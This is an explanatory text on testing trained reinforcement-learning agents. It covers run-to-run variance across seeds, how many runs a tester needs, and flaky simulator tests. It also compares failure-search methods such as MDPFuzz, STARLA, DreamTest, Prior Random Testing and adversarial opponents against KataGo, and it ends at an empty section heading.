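Suppose a developer changes the parking agent's training program and trains a new agent. The old agent parked successfully in 93 per cent of test episodes, and the new one in 86 per cent. The change may have introduced a bug. But a number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training, and the old program might have produced an 86 per cent agent with a different seed. To find out whether the change is to blame, the developer has to train several agents with each version, which takes far more computing than rerunning a failed test.

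### Where the randomness comes from

Training a digit classifier involves chance. The program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the images before each pass through them. Hardware can add a little more variation, because a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 comes to 0 because rounding wipes out the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) comes to 1.

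Training an agent involves all of this, and the agent also tries random actions to explore. The environment may be random too, for example in how other cars move. The agent's own behaviour also determines its later training data, whereas a classifier trains on the same 60,000 images no matter which ones it gets wrong. An agent that happens to crash on its first few approaches from the left may stop trying them and so never learn to do them well.

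A toy model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose an agent can approach its parking spot equally well from the left or the right, and starts with one remembered success on each side. In every episode it picks a side with a probability equal to that side's share of past successes, and it always succeeds. After one success on the left, the chance of choosing left rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second, to 3/4. Over 100 episodes, every number of left-hand approaches from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance that one side gets at least 90 of them is 22/101, or about 22 per cent. If the agent tossed a fair coin each time, that chance would be practically zero. Real training programs force some exploration, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

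### How much do trained agents differ?

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with identical settings and different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves, which differed with p = 0.0016 even though all ten agents came from the same program. If one group had used an old method and the other a new one, the result would have looked like a clear improvement. The experiment shows that such false alarms can happen, but not how often, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways and some of those splits will show striking differences by chance.

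Researchers at the time rarely ran enough agents to notice. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers reported only their best runs, and picking the highest of several scores biases the result upwards, according to *Let's Play Again* (2019). If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of five runs is on average 5.8 points above the true mean.

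Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem on a larger scale by running each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. They then drew small sets of these runs to imitate published studies, most of which had used three or five. The median score varied so much between sets that at least one published ranking was probably wrong. They needed 25 runs to detect a 25 per cent improvement with the median, and 100 runs to detect a 10 per cent improvement. Few teams have the computing power for that, since even five runs on each of about 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time under the standard procedure.

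Few studies measure the variation of both agents and supervised models on the same task, so it is harder to say how much more agents vary. *SD-Search* (2026) comes close, with small language models that answer questions using a search engine. Over five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.8 percentage points for each of two reinforcement learning methods and 0.7 for a model trained on worked examples. Five runs are far too few to establish a difference of 0.1. The feedback loop evidently doesn't always cause large variation, perhaps because these models could already do much of the task before reinforcement learning began.

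Agents trained from scratch can vary much more. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), one training program produced agents that reached their goals in 26 to 67 per cent of evaluations. Training scores were a poor guide to these results. An agent that scored 0.39 in training succeeded in 67 per cent of evaluations, while one that scored 0.40 succeeded in 43 per cent. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes and so can't influence their own data, and it found a standard deviation between seeds of only about 3 to 8 points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is weak evidence that feedback enlarges small differences.

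### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, the seed typically controls the order of the training tasks and the answers the model samples. In *WinDOM* (2026), it also controlled which 8,000 tasks the model trained on. Studies from 2026 found very different amounts of variation between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, and *PRIOR* (2026) trained models from two different starting points to answer questions about images. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) combined reinforcement learning with copying a stronger model's corrections to make a computer-use agent click a search filter it kept overlooking.

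| Source | Task | Runs | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Code, 32 billion weights | 3 | up to 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Code, 7 billion weights | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *PRIOR* | Images, one starting point | 3 | 0.19 |
| *PRIOR* | Images, the other starting point | 3 | 1.08 |
| Sahu and Pandey | Clicking the filter | 5 | 35 |

Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation can easily be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, so the difference between the two figures for images may be due to chance.

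The last row is unlike the others, with the five agents clicking the filter in 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent of the situations that called for it. In a separate check, Sahu and Pandey trained twice with identical settings and got 5 per cent the first time and 86 per cent the second. The results seem to cluster around a low and a high value, although the evidence for two clusters is modest (p = 0.07 with ten runs). In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey had concluded from 0 successes in 14 that training could not correct this mistake, but they withdrew the claim after repeating the experiment. A second model learned the same click much more reliably.

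Seeds caused little of this variation. Sahu and Pandey trained agents on three separately collected batches of data, with eight seeds each. On the filter task, the choice of batch accounted for 48 per cent of the variance and the training seed for about 10 per cent. Much of the rest was variation between runs that neither factor explained. A tester who changes the seed but reuses the same batch will therefore underestimate how much the results can vary.

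A lucky run can also hide a bug. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic with rewards assigned at random, as a badly broken checker might do. Over 16 runs the average gain was 4.5 percentage points, but one run took the model from 13.5 to 80 per cent, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. A developer who saw only the 80 per cent run would think the reward was working very well.

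Some variation in scores comes from the test rather than the training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small sets of questions. One set has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds about 3 points. Repeating the test and averaging the scores reduces this noise. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged 16 answers per question over six benchmarks, and three separate training runs scored between 49.5 and 50.2 per cent.

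### Different programs for the same algorithm

A developer who suspects a bug might compare the program with another implementation of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of the TRPO algorithm. On the simulated runner, with the same settings, their average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues studied TRPO and its successor PPO and found that seemingly minor coding choices can make an algorithm better or worse.

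Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, used such comparisons for systematic differential testing. They gave five popular implementations of PPO the same settings and used each to train five agents on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 agents in all. Half of the agents from three implementations scored higher than a professional human player, compared with less than 15 per cent of those from the other two. The developers of one of the weak implementations traced its poor results to a misleading code example in their own repository.

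The three better implementations also differed significantly from one another in nine of the 56 games. At a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about three such results, and only four of the nine remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. But the differences are unmistakable in some games, such as Atlantis, where two implementations averaged about 881,000 and 946,000 points and the third about 2,088,000. The third allowed longer episodes. When Hundal and colleagues gave it the same limit as the others, 108,000 frames, its average fell to about 848,000, and the differences in two other games also stopped being significant. Two other discrepancies in the code had no noticeable effect.

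The implementation with the longer episodes was the original one, so it isn't obvious which version had the bug.

Such differences can change published conclusions. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that treated implementations as interchangeable. They used a different implementation to repeat three experiments from an earlier study of the best settings for the DDPG algorithm. The earlier study had found a clear winner among three network sizes and another among three reward scales. In the repeat, each winner tied with at least one alternative, while the conclusion about batch size held up. Hundal and colleagues call the changed outcomes "flipped", which is a little strong, because none of the losing settings became the winner and a moderate difference can easily go undetected in five runs.

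### How many runs does a tester need?

Suppose the developer of the parking agent trains five agents with the correct program and five with a version that has a bug. Their success rates, in per cent, are:

| Program | Five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93, 88, 95, 84, 90 | 90 |
| Buggy | 86, 91, 79, 88, 81 | 85 |

The averages differ by 5 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is −1.8 to 11.8. That interval includes zero, so the developer can't rule out that the programs are equally good. With 16 training runs of each program and the same averages and spread, the interval would be 1.6 to 8.4, which excludes zero.

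The developer can estimate the necessary number of runs in advance. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning of language models, gives the standard formula:

n ≈ 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs for each version, σ the standard deviation between runs, and Δ the difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Verma measured a σ of 5 points in his own runs. At that value, detecting a drop of 5 points takes 16 runs per version, a drop of 3 points takes 44, and a drop of 2 points takes almost 100. A tester who only cares about drops can replace 1.96 with 1.64, which reduces the 16 runs to 13. Comparing a single run of each version is unreliable, because if a bug lowers the average score by 5 points, the buggy agent will still score higher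 about 24 per cent of the time.

A bug that makes the agent slightly worse takes many more runs to detect than one that causes a large drop in performance. If a bug stops the agent from learning at all, two or three runs of each version will usually make that obvious.

Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the number of runs needed. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compared two robot-control networks over five seeds. Their scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points but rose and fell together, and one network led on every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. If the runs were treated as unrelated, the formula would give about 24 seeds as the number needed to detect the average lead of 1.1 points. Sharing seeds helps only if a given seed affects both versions' scores similarly. A code change that draws one extra random number can shift every later draw, and then runs with the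 same seed no longer form natural pairs.

When scores don't follow a bell curve, a tester can use the bootstrap to find a confidence interval for the average score. A program draws a new set of scores at random from the measured ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the averages is the confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues recommend doing this across many tasks at once, drawing separately within each task, because a handful of runs on one task gives too few scores to draw from.

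They also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Take eight agents that succeed in 0, 5, 86, 88, 90, 91, 93 and 95 per cent of episodes. The ordinary mean is 68.5, while the interquartile mean is 88.75. The interquartile mean is steadier for comparing algorithms because one extreme result hardly affects it. It can be a bad choice for a tester, since here it leaves out the two agents that failed to learn. It is better to report the share of failed agents alongside it.

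That share also helps the tester interpret a single suspicious result. If a correct program produces a bad agent in 10 per cent of runs, one bad agent is weak evidence of a bug, but three in a row would happen by chance only 0.1 per cent of the time. If the share is 30 per cent, that probability rises to 2.7 per cent. The tester can calculate these probabilities only after running a version known to be correct. Researchers who plant faults to evaluate a test suite need similar statistics to decide whether a faulty program really behaves differently.

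### One agent or the whole recipe?

A tester can measure how often a particular trained agent fails, or how often the training program and its settings produce a bad agent. A company that will install one agent and never retrain it needs only the first measurement, while a company that retrains every month needs both.

For one agent, the sample consists of episodes. Suppose the tester wants to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails in less than 0.1 per cent of episodes. An agent that fails exactly that often gets through n episodes without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ, and this has to be at most 0.05:

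n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, so n = 2,995

At 30 seconds each, 2,995 episodes take about 25 hours, and all of them have to succeed. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 episodes. Testers must also draw the configurations at random from the conditions the agent will face in use, not from a deliberate search for failures.

Testing the recipe requires a sample of trained agents. Testing ten agents in this way takes about 250 hours, on top of the time to train them. If all ten pass, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the recipe produces bad agents less than 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Lowering that limit to under 10 per cent would require 29 agents that all pass, or about 725 hours of testing.

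Running more episodes with the same ten agents doesn't help tell a bug from an unlucky training run. Pooling the results doesn't help either, because ten agents that each fail in 0.1 per cent of episodes have the same average as nine perfect agents and one that fails in 1 per cent. The same distinction applies to supervised models, but testing a classifier on 3,000 labelled images takes seconds, so most of the time needed to check 29 classifiers is spent training them.

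### Tests that pass and fail at random

A test can pass on one run and fail on the next, even with the same trained agent and starting configuration. Programmers call such a test flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (processes that run at the same time, in no fixed order) as causes in simulators. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, vehicles choose a direction at random when they enter an intersection. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues say they know of no way to control this.

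Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that only 1 to 5 per cent of tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failed test. The researchers discarded those tests.

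Discarding flaky tests is convenient but risky, because some of them are the near misses that a tester most wants to know about. If a car clears an obstacle by two centimetres, a tiny variation in the physics can turn the pass into a crash. It is safer to rerun the test and record how often it fails. A scenario that ends in a crash 30 per cent of the time has a 70 per cent chance of passing a single run, but less than a 3 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting the results they agree on. This filters out quirks of one simulator, but it may also filter out a real failure that only the more realistic one reproduces.

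Fixing the seed makes a failure easier to reproduce and debug, but it doesn't always make training runs repeatable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, shows how to set the seeds of Python and its numerical libraries and how to request deterministic arithmetic, but warns that this can slow training and may not cover every operation. When Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 100 times and then repeated the runs with the same seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Even when runs repeat exactly, they show only how the program behaves with that seed, so a bug that ruins half of all training runs will go unnoticed if the chosen seed produces a run it doesn't affect.

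Results that look like bad luck can also have an ordinary cause. Sahu and Pandey ran the same agent on the same task in two sets of five attempts. It succeeded in every attempt in the first set and none in the second. The server was reloading the model before every attempt. When they loaded it once and kept it in memory, the results became stable.

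## Which methods find failures in trained agents, and how well do they work?

Random testing is the simplest way to look for an agent's failures. The tester draws valid configurations at random, runs an episode from each, and uses the oracle to identify failures. This requires no training log, access to the network or settings, and the share of tests that fail is a fair estimate of the agent's failure rate. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it finds failures with less effort, and some published methods don't always do so.

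The average number of random tests needed to find a failure is easy to predict. It is 1/p, where p is the share of configurations in which the agent fails. Lin and colleagues trained a Cart Pole agent that failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests, so finding the first failure should take about 442 tests on average. Over 20 attempts, the average was 491.5. This gap is normal because the number of tests varies so much between attempts that an average over 20 attempts is typically off by about a fifth.

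Lin and colleagues count the tests needed to find a first failure, while most other researchers count the failures found within a fixed budget. A search that finds one failure and then tries hundreds of slight variations of it will do well on the second measure, even if all those failures have the same cause.

### Mutating the starting state

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapted fuzzing to agents. Its tool alters only the start of an episode and looks for crashes rather than odd decisions, because agents usually recover from odd decisions. In one experiment, Pang and colleagues forced a self-driving agent to steer hard left or right at random moments of a ten-second drive. Forcing one of the 100 decisions in a drive caused no collisions in 1,000 drives, and forcing 50 caused a collision in only 11.5 per cent of drives.

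MDPFuzz works as follows:

1. Collect a pool of random starting states and run an episode from each.
2. Measure the sensitivity of each start by shifting it slightly and running it again. Sensitivity is the change in return divided by the size of the shift.
3. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. Alter it slightly and run an episode.
4. If the agent crashes, save the new start as a failing test. Otherwise, add it to the pool if its return is lower than that of the start it came from, or if its sequence of states is unusual.
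5. Go back to step 3 until time runs out.

Suppose moving a car's starting position by 0.1 metres changes the return from −20 to −26. The sensitivity of that position is 6/0.1 = 60. If the same shift from another starting position changes the return by 0.5, that position's sensitivity is 5, and MDPFuzz picks it a twelfth as often.

To judge whether a sequence is unusual, MDPFuzz estimates its probability density among the sequences it has already seen:

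d = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

Here p(sₜ) is the density of a single state and p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) that of two successive states. Dividing the second by the first gives the density of the next state given the present one, which is sufficient if the process is Markov. The tool estimates both densities with Gaussian mixture models, which are sums of bell curves fitted to the data. For a sequence of three states with p(s₀) = 0.4, p(s₀, s₁) = 0.1, p(s₁) = 0.5 and p(s₁, s₂) = 0.04, the result is 0.4 · 0.25 · 0.08 = 0.008. This is below the tool's threshold of 0.01, so the tool adds the start to the pool and updates its models to stop treating similar sequences as new.

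Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five systems, including two that drive cars and one that steers aircraft away from collisions. On average, it found between 81 and 162 crashes per system. It found fewer when they switched off the density check, which they considered strong evidence that the check helps. They retrained the aircraft networks on some of the crashes, after labelling the right actions by hand. A new 12-hour run found 29 crashes instead of 139. They did not compare MDPFuzz with random testing.

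### The replication

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues found serious bugs in the original code. In a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored the simulator's live state in the pool instead of a copy. By the end of each episode, the stored "starting state" had turned into the final state, which could already be a failure. In a walking task, about 20 per cent of the mutations changed nothing. The original paper had compared its results with a version without the density check, but the code included that version for only one task. Even there, it still calculated the densities without using them, which wasted time in a time-limited comparison.

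With the bugs fixed, the version without the density check found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four original tasks. In the landmark game, MDPFuzz found more only when the copying bug was present, so the bug probably affected the published result.

Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote both versions from the published description and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. Both found more failures than random testing on six tasks and about as many on the seventh, Lunar Lander. The version without the density check always found at least as many failures as the full version, including 175 per cent more on the aircraft task and 33 per cent more in the CARLA driving simulator. Calculating densities more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

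Changing the density check's settings didn't fix it. Mazouni and colleagues tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two settings, and found no combination that worked best across tasks. They noticed that most densities were close to either zero or infinity, as one would expect from multiplying so many numbers. A hundred factors of 0.5 give less than 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 2 give more than 10³⁰. The formula therefore can't distinguish a slightly unusual episode from a very unusual one.

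These results support the simple part of MDPFuzz, mutating starts that are sensitive or lead to low returns, but two details weaken that support. Lunar Lander was the only task where fuzzing gave no advantage, and its agent was the most reliable of the seven, with a failure rate of about 0.5 per cent. In CARLA and the landmark game, random testing seemed to find a wider variety of failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on a few clusters.

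CureFuzz, the curiosity-driven fuzzer by He and colleagues, measures novelty with less computation. It uses two small networks. T has fixed random weights, and P is trained to copy T's output on the states that come up in testing. The novelty of a state s is the copying error, ‖T(s) − P(s)‖², which is large for states unlike those P was trained on. In 12-hour runs, CureFuzz found more crashes than MDPFuzz on all five systems, including 658 versus 126 on the walking task and 295 versus 120 for one of the driving agents.

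MDPFuzz is a weak baseline, given how well the version without densities performs. CureFuzz also changes how the fuzzer picks starting states, favouring those with low returns, so curiosity may not explain all of its improvement over MDPFuzz.

### Recombining whole episodes

STARLA, the method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of episodes and breeds new ones from those that look most likely to contain a functional fault. It scores each episode in three ways and tries to make every score as low as possible:

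- the return;
- 1 minus the probability of a functional fault, according to a learned predictor;
- the agent's certainty, measured as the average gap between the probabilities of its chosen action and the next most likely one.

The predictor needs a compact description of an episode, so STARLA groups states that the agent values alike. The agent in question is a Q-learning agent, whose network estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward it expects after taking action a in state s. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action a,

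⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d sets how coarse the groups are. Suppose there are two actions, with values of 3.2 and 4.7 in one state and 3.8 and 4.1 in another. With d = 1 both states round up to (4, 5), so they share a group. With d = 0.5 they don't. The predictor, a random forest, then looks only at which groups an episode passes through.

STARLA uses the same groups to combine episodes. It cuts one episode at a random point, finds another episode that passes through the same group of states, and swaps their endings. This takes no simulation, but the resulting episode may be impossible. STARLA also mutates episodes by changing one state slightly and simulating what follows. At the end, it runs the most promising episodes to check them.

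That final check is rather lenient. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the spliced episode, STARLA replaces the real state with the recorded one and lets the agent choose again. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by the similarity of the two states. In Cart Pole, the cosine distance between them was below 0.25 in 94 per cent of such cases. But a cosine distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees between the state vectors, and the measure ignores their length, so a cart with twice the position, speed and tilt of another would be at a distance of zero from it.

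STARLA found more faulty episodes than random testing with the same number of runs. In 5,441 runs of Cart Pole, STARLA found 2,367 faulty episodes and random testing found 1,789. In 2,948 runs of Mountain Car, they found 466 and 390. These run counts exclude the random episodes that STARLA needs to start its search. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included those episodes, STARLA's advantage fell to 25 per cent in Cart Pole and 11 per cent in Mountain Car.

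The agents also performed poorly. In random testing, the Cart Pole agent ran off the track in about a third of its episodes and lasted an average of only 124 steps out of 200. A developer with such an agent should train it longer before searching for its rarer faults. The experiment doesn't show whether STARLA would help with an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes.

### Predicting failures from the training log

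An agent plays thousands of episodes during training, and the log records which ones it failed. In 2018 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed using this history to train a failure predictor, then using the predictor to choose which configurations to test first. Such a predictor is a surrogate model, since it stands in for computationally intensive simulations. The method depends on the finished agent struggling with the same things as its weaker, earlier versions. Pang and colleagues object that this makes it hard to discover new kinds of failure.

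INDAGO, the tool by Biagiola and Tonella, uses such a predictor to search for failures. A small network takes a configuration, such as a parking layout, and estimates the probability of failure. Then either a genetic algorithm or a hill climber looks for configurations with a high estimate. The hill climber repeatedly changes a configuration in the direction that raises the estimate. Both algorithms start from failures in the log. INDAGO runs only the configurations that the search proposes in the simulator.

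INDAGO uses just the configuration and outcome of each logged episode and ignores everything in between. DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, uses the steps as well. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in an environment, and has it imagine the whole episode:

1. From the log, the model learns to predict each next observation and reward, the agent's next action, whether the episode ends, and whether it ends in failure.
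2. Given a new configuration, the model predicts the agent's first action, then what follows from it, and so on to the end of the episode. It runs neither the simulator nor the agent.
3. It imagines K versions of the episode, because its predictions include some randomness.
4. It combines the predictions into a score.

The score for a configuration c is

s(c) = (1/K) · Σₖ Σₜ wₖₜ · fₖₜ

where fₖₜ is the predicted chance of failure if imagined episode k ends at step t, and wₖₜ is the predicted probability that it ends there. Take an imagined episode of three steps, with a chance of ending of 0.1 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 1 at the third. The weights are 0.1, then 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, then 0.45. If the chances of failure are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.56.

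Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on the parking agent, on a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, and on DonkeyCar, an agent that drives round a track using camera images. They ran 50 configurations from each method, repeated this ten times, and counted only failures that were not already in the training log. Each surrogate was an average of ten separately trained models.

| New failures in 50 tests | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
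|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with its best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival surrogate with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4 | under 1 |

DreamTest leads its best rival by 29, 22 and 79 per cent. The difference on the humanoid could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the differences on parking and DonkeyCar probably are not. The ranking also depends on the search method. With the genetic algorithm on parking, INDAGO's small network found slightly more failures than DreamTest (11.2 against 10.1).

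The result for random testing on DonkeyCar looks too low. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged roads with the finished agent, it failed on 12.8 per cent of them, or about six in 50. The random roads were probably easier than the logged ones, so the table overstates a surrogate's advantage over random testing there.

The improvement on DonkeyCar seems to come from imagining the episode. When Xu and colleagues kept the same trained model but predicted failures directly from the configuration, the accuracy score fell from 0.393 to 0.177. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the failure rate. The score hardly changed on the humanoid, presumably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

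A surrogate reduces testing time by less than it reduces the number of tests. For parking, training ten DreamTest models takes about 200 minutes, and searching for and running 50 configurations takes up to an hour. With a failure rate of 1.4 per cent and half a minute per test, random testing would take about 8.6 hours to find 14.5 failures. So DreamTest roughly halves the time for a single round of testing. It saves far more time when each test takes 20 minutes or needs a real robot, or when the team reuses the models.

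### Old labels and old failures

A training log records how the agent performed at the time, so a layout it failed on early in training may be easy for the finished agent. Xu and colleagues re-ran 4,547 logged parking configurations with the finished agent, and only 91 of the outcomes (2 per cent) changed. But 71 of those changed from failure to success, which is about 60 per cent of all the failures in that part of the log. The other 20 changed from success to failure. Overall, the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent.

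Old labels can make an agent look better as well as worse. On DonkeyCar, 227 failures became successes and 291 successes became failures, so the failure rate rose from 11.5 to 12.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance in the simulator rather than learning.

Earlier evaluations of surrogates treated the logged labels as correct, so a surrogate scored higher for predicting failures that the agent had since learned to avoid, and lower for predicting new ones. DreamTest still had the highest average accuracy with the new labels. But a tester who reported the logged parking failures as faults in the finished agent would be wrong about most of them.

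Replayed failures distort comparisons more. A search that starts from known failures can return one of them unchanged, or nearly so, and earlier studies counted it as a success. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest with the genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log, leaving 3.8 new ones. Ranking 3,000 fresh configurations and testing the top 50 produced 12.2 new failures. Counting the copies would have made the genetic algorithm look about three times as effective as ranking, even though it found fewer new failures.

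Leaving out exact copies of logged failures can still let near-copies through. Xu and colleagues call a configuration new if any of its numbers differs from a logged failure after rounding to four decimal places, so moving a car by a millimetre can be enough. They therefore also grouped failures by how the episode unfolded. The genetic algorithm's new DonkeyCar failures covered an average of 1.1 groups per run, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

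### Spreading tests out, hardest first

Prior Random Testing, by Lin and colleagues, builds on adaptive random testing, an older method for ordinary software, and needs neither a log nor the reward. Because failures tend to cluster, tests near one that passed will probably pass too, so each new test should be far from all the earlier ones.

With one variable this is easy. Suppose a starting position can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the largest gap is 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest test. But 1 is 0.3 away from the nearest test, so it comes next, followed by 0.5. With many variables, finding the most isolated point takes too much computing, so the method chooses one coordinate at a time:

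1. Find the variable with the largest gap between earlier tests, and choose a value in that gap.
2. Keep only the earlier tests with similar values of that variable.
3. Repeat with the remaining variables and tests until every variable has a value.

This procedure favours the edges of the range, which helps when the hardest tasks are there. In Cart Pole, for instance, the hardest start has a fast cart far from the centre and a tilted, moving pole. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at a standstill in the valley, which is near the middle of the range, so the tester swaps the edges and the middle. For a variable from 0 to 1, a value t in the lower half becomes 0.5 − t and one in the upper half becomes 1.5 − t, so both ends move to 0.5.

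Lin and colleagues tested four well-trained agents, each with a failure rate below 0.5 per cent. The average number of tests to the first failure, over 20 attempts, was:

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |

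Prior Random Testing needed between 58 and 87 per cent fewer tests than random testing. All four guided methods in the study (MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and two others) were slower than random testing on Cart Pole, where every successful episode earns the same return, so the return cannot guide the search towards failures. On Mountain Car, low returns surround the region of failures, and MDPFuzz did best by a wide margin.

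MDPFuzz's 96 makes it look better than it is, however, because the table leaves out the 2,000 random tests that it and CureFuzz began with, all of which the agent had passed. At this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random tests have about a two-in-three chance of including a failure, which means many testers would have found one before starting the fuzzer. For the humanoid, Lin and colleagues had to switch off MDPFuzz's density check because analysing a single test took about 553 seconds.

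The main weakness of Prior Random Testing is that the tester has to know which situations are hard. In Mountain Car the guess was slightly off, since the failures lay to the right of the valley floor, but the method still needed 80 per cent fewer tests than random testing. A worse guess would mean more tests. An agent can also pass a hard task and fail an easier one, as Eniser and colleagues showed, and then only the even spread of tests helps to find the failure. The evidence also covers only the first failure, so it doesn't show whether the method would find the most failures in a long campaign. But the method is simple and takes little computation, so it is sensible to try it first when an agent is nearly reliable and its task has an obvious measure of difficulty.

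### Hard tests that an agent could pass

Another way to get hard tests is to start the agent at or near a boundary state, which is a state just short of failure. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Martin Tappler and colleagues, finds these states without involving the agent. A program searches for any sequence of actions that completes the task, and the boundary states are the places where it has to back up from a dead end. The search needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

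Most of these methods produce tests for one agent, and a team that trains a new agent has to start again. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to select tests that are useful for many agents. It runs each candidate test with m strong agents and gives it a difficulty score:

difficulty = (number of agents that fail) / m, or 0 if they all fail

With 15 agents, a test that 14 fail scores 0.93, but one that all 15 fail scores 0 because it may be impossible. To keep the suite varied, the method groups tests by how differently the agents act and how sure they are of their actions, then keeps the hardest test in each group. The researchers tried the method on four small video games and checked the results with 20 other agents. In a submarine game, those agents failed 60.7 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 49.8 per cent of tests chosen because a single agent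 had failed them.

The experiment also casts doubt on failure counts from fuzzing. In a version of Space Invaders, only about 38 per cent of the failures MDPFuzz generated for one agent were tests that any of the agents could pass. Many of the others were probably impossible, for example because a shot was about to hit the player. Pang and colleagues checked that their starting states were solvable, but a tester who skips this step can report many failures that no agent could have avoided.

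### Opponents trained to win

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment, so a tester can search for failures by training an opponent to cause them. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second agent by reinforcement learning to beat it. This adversary eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

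The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. Its most effective strategy gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds. KataGo doesn't detect the threat to the ring until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat strong Go programs without computer help.

KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and ordinary strong opponents don't play as the adversary did. KataGo had excellent results against those opponents, and more games against them would probably not have revealed the weakness. The failures could happen in real games, since the adversary made only legal moves. They were also avoidable, since players far weaker than KataGo can beat the adversary.

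The weakness was hard to remove. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including repeated training against new adversaries and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations of the same ring. An agent can therefore learn to handle the attacks in a test suite of old failures and still have the underlying fault.

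### What researchers have tested

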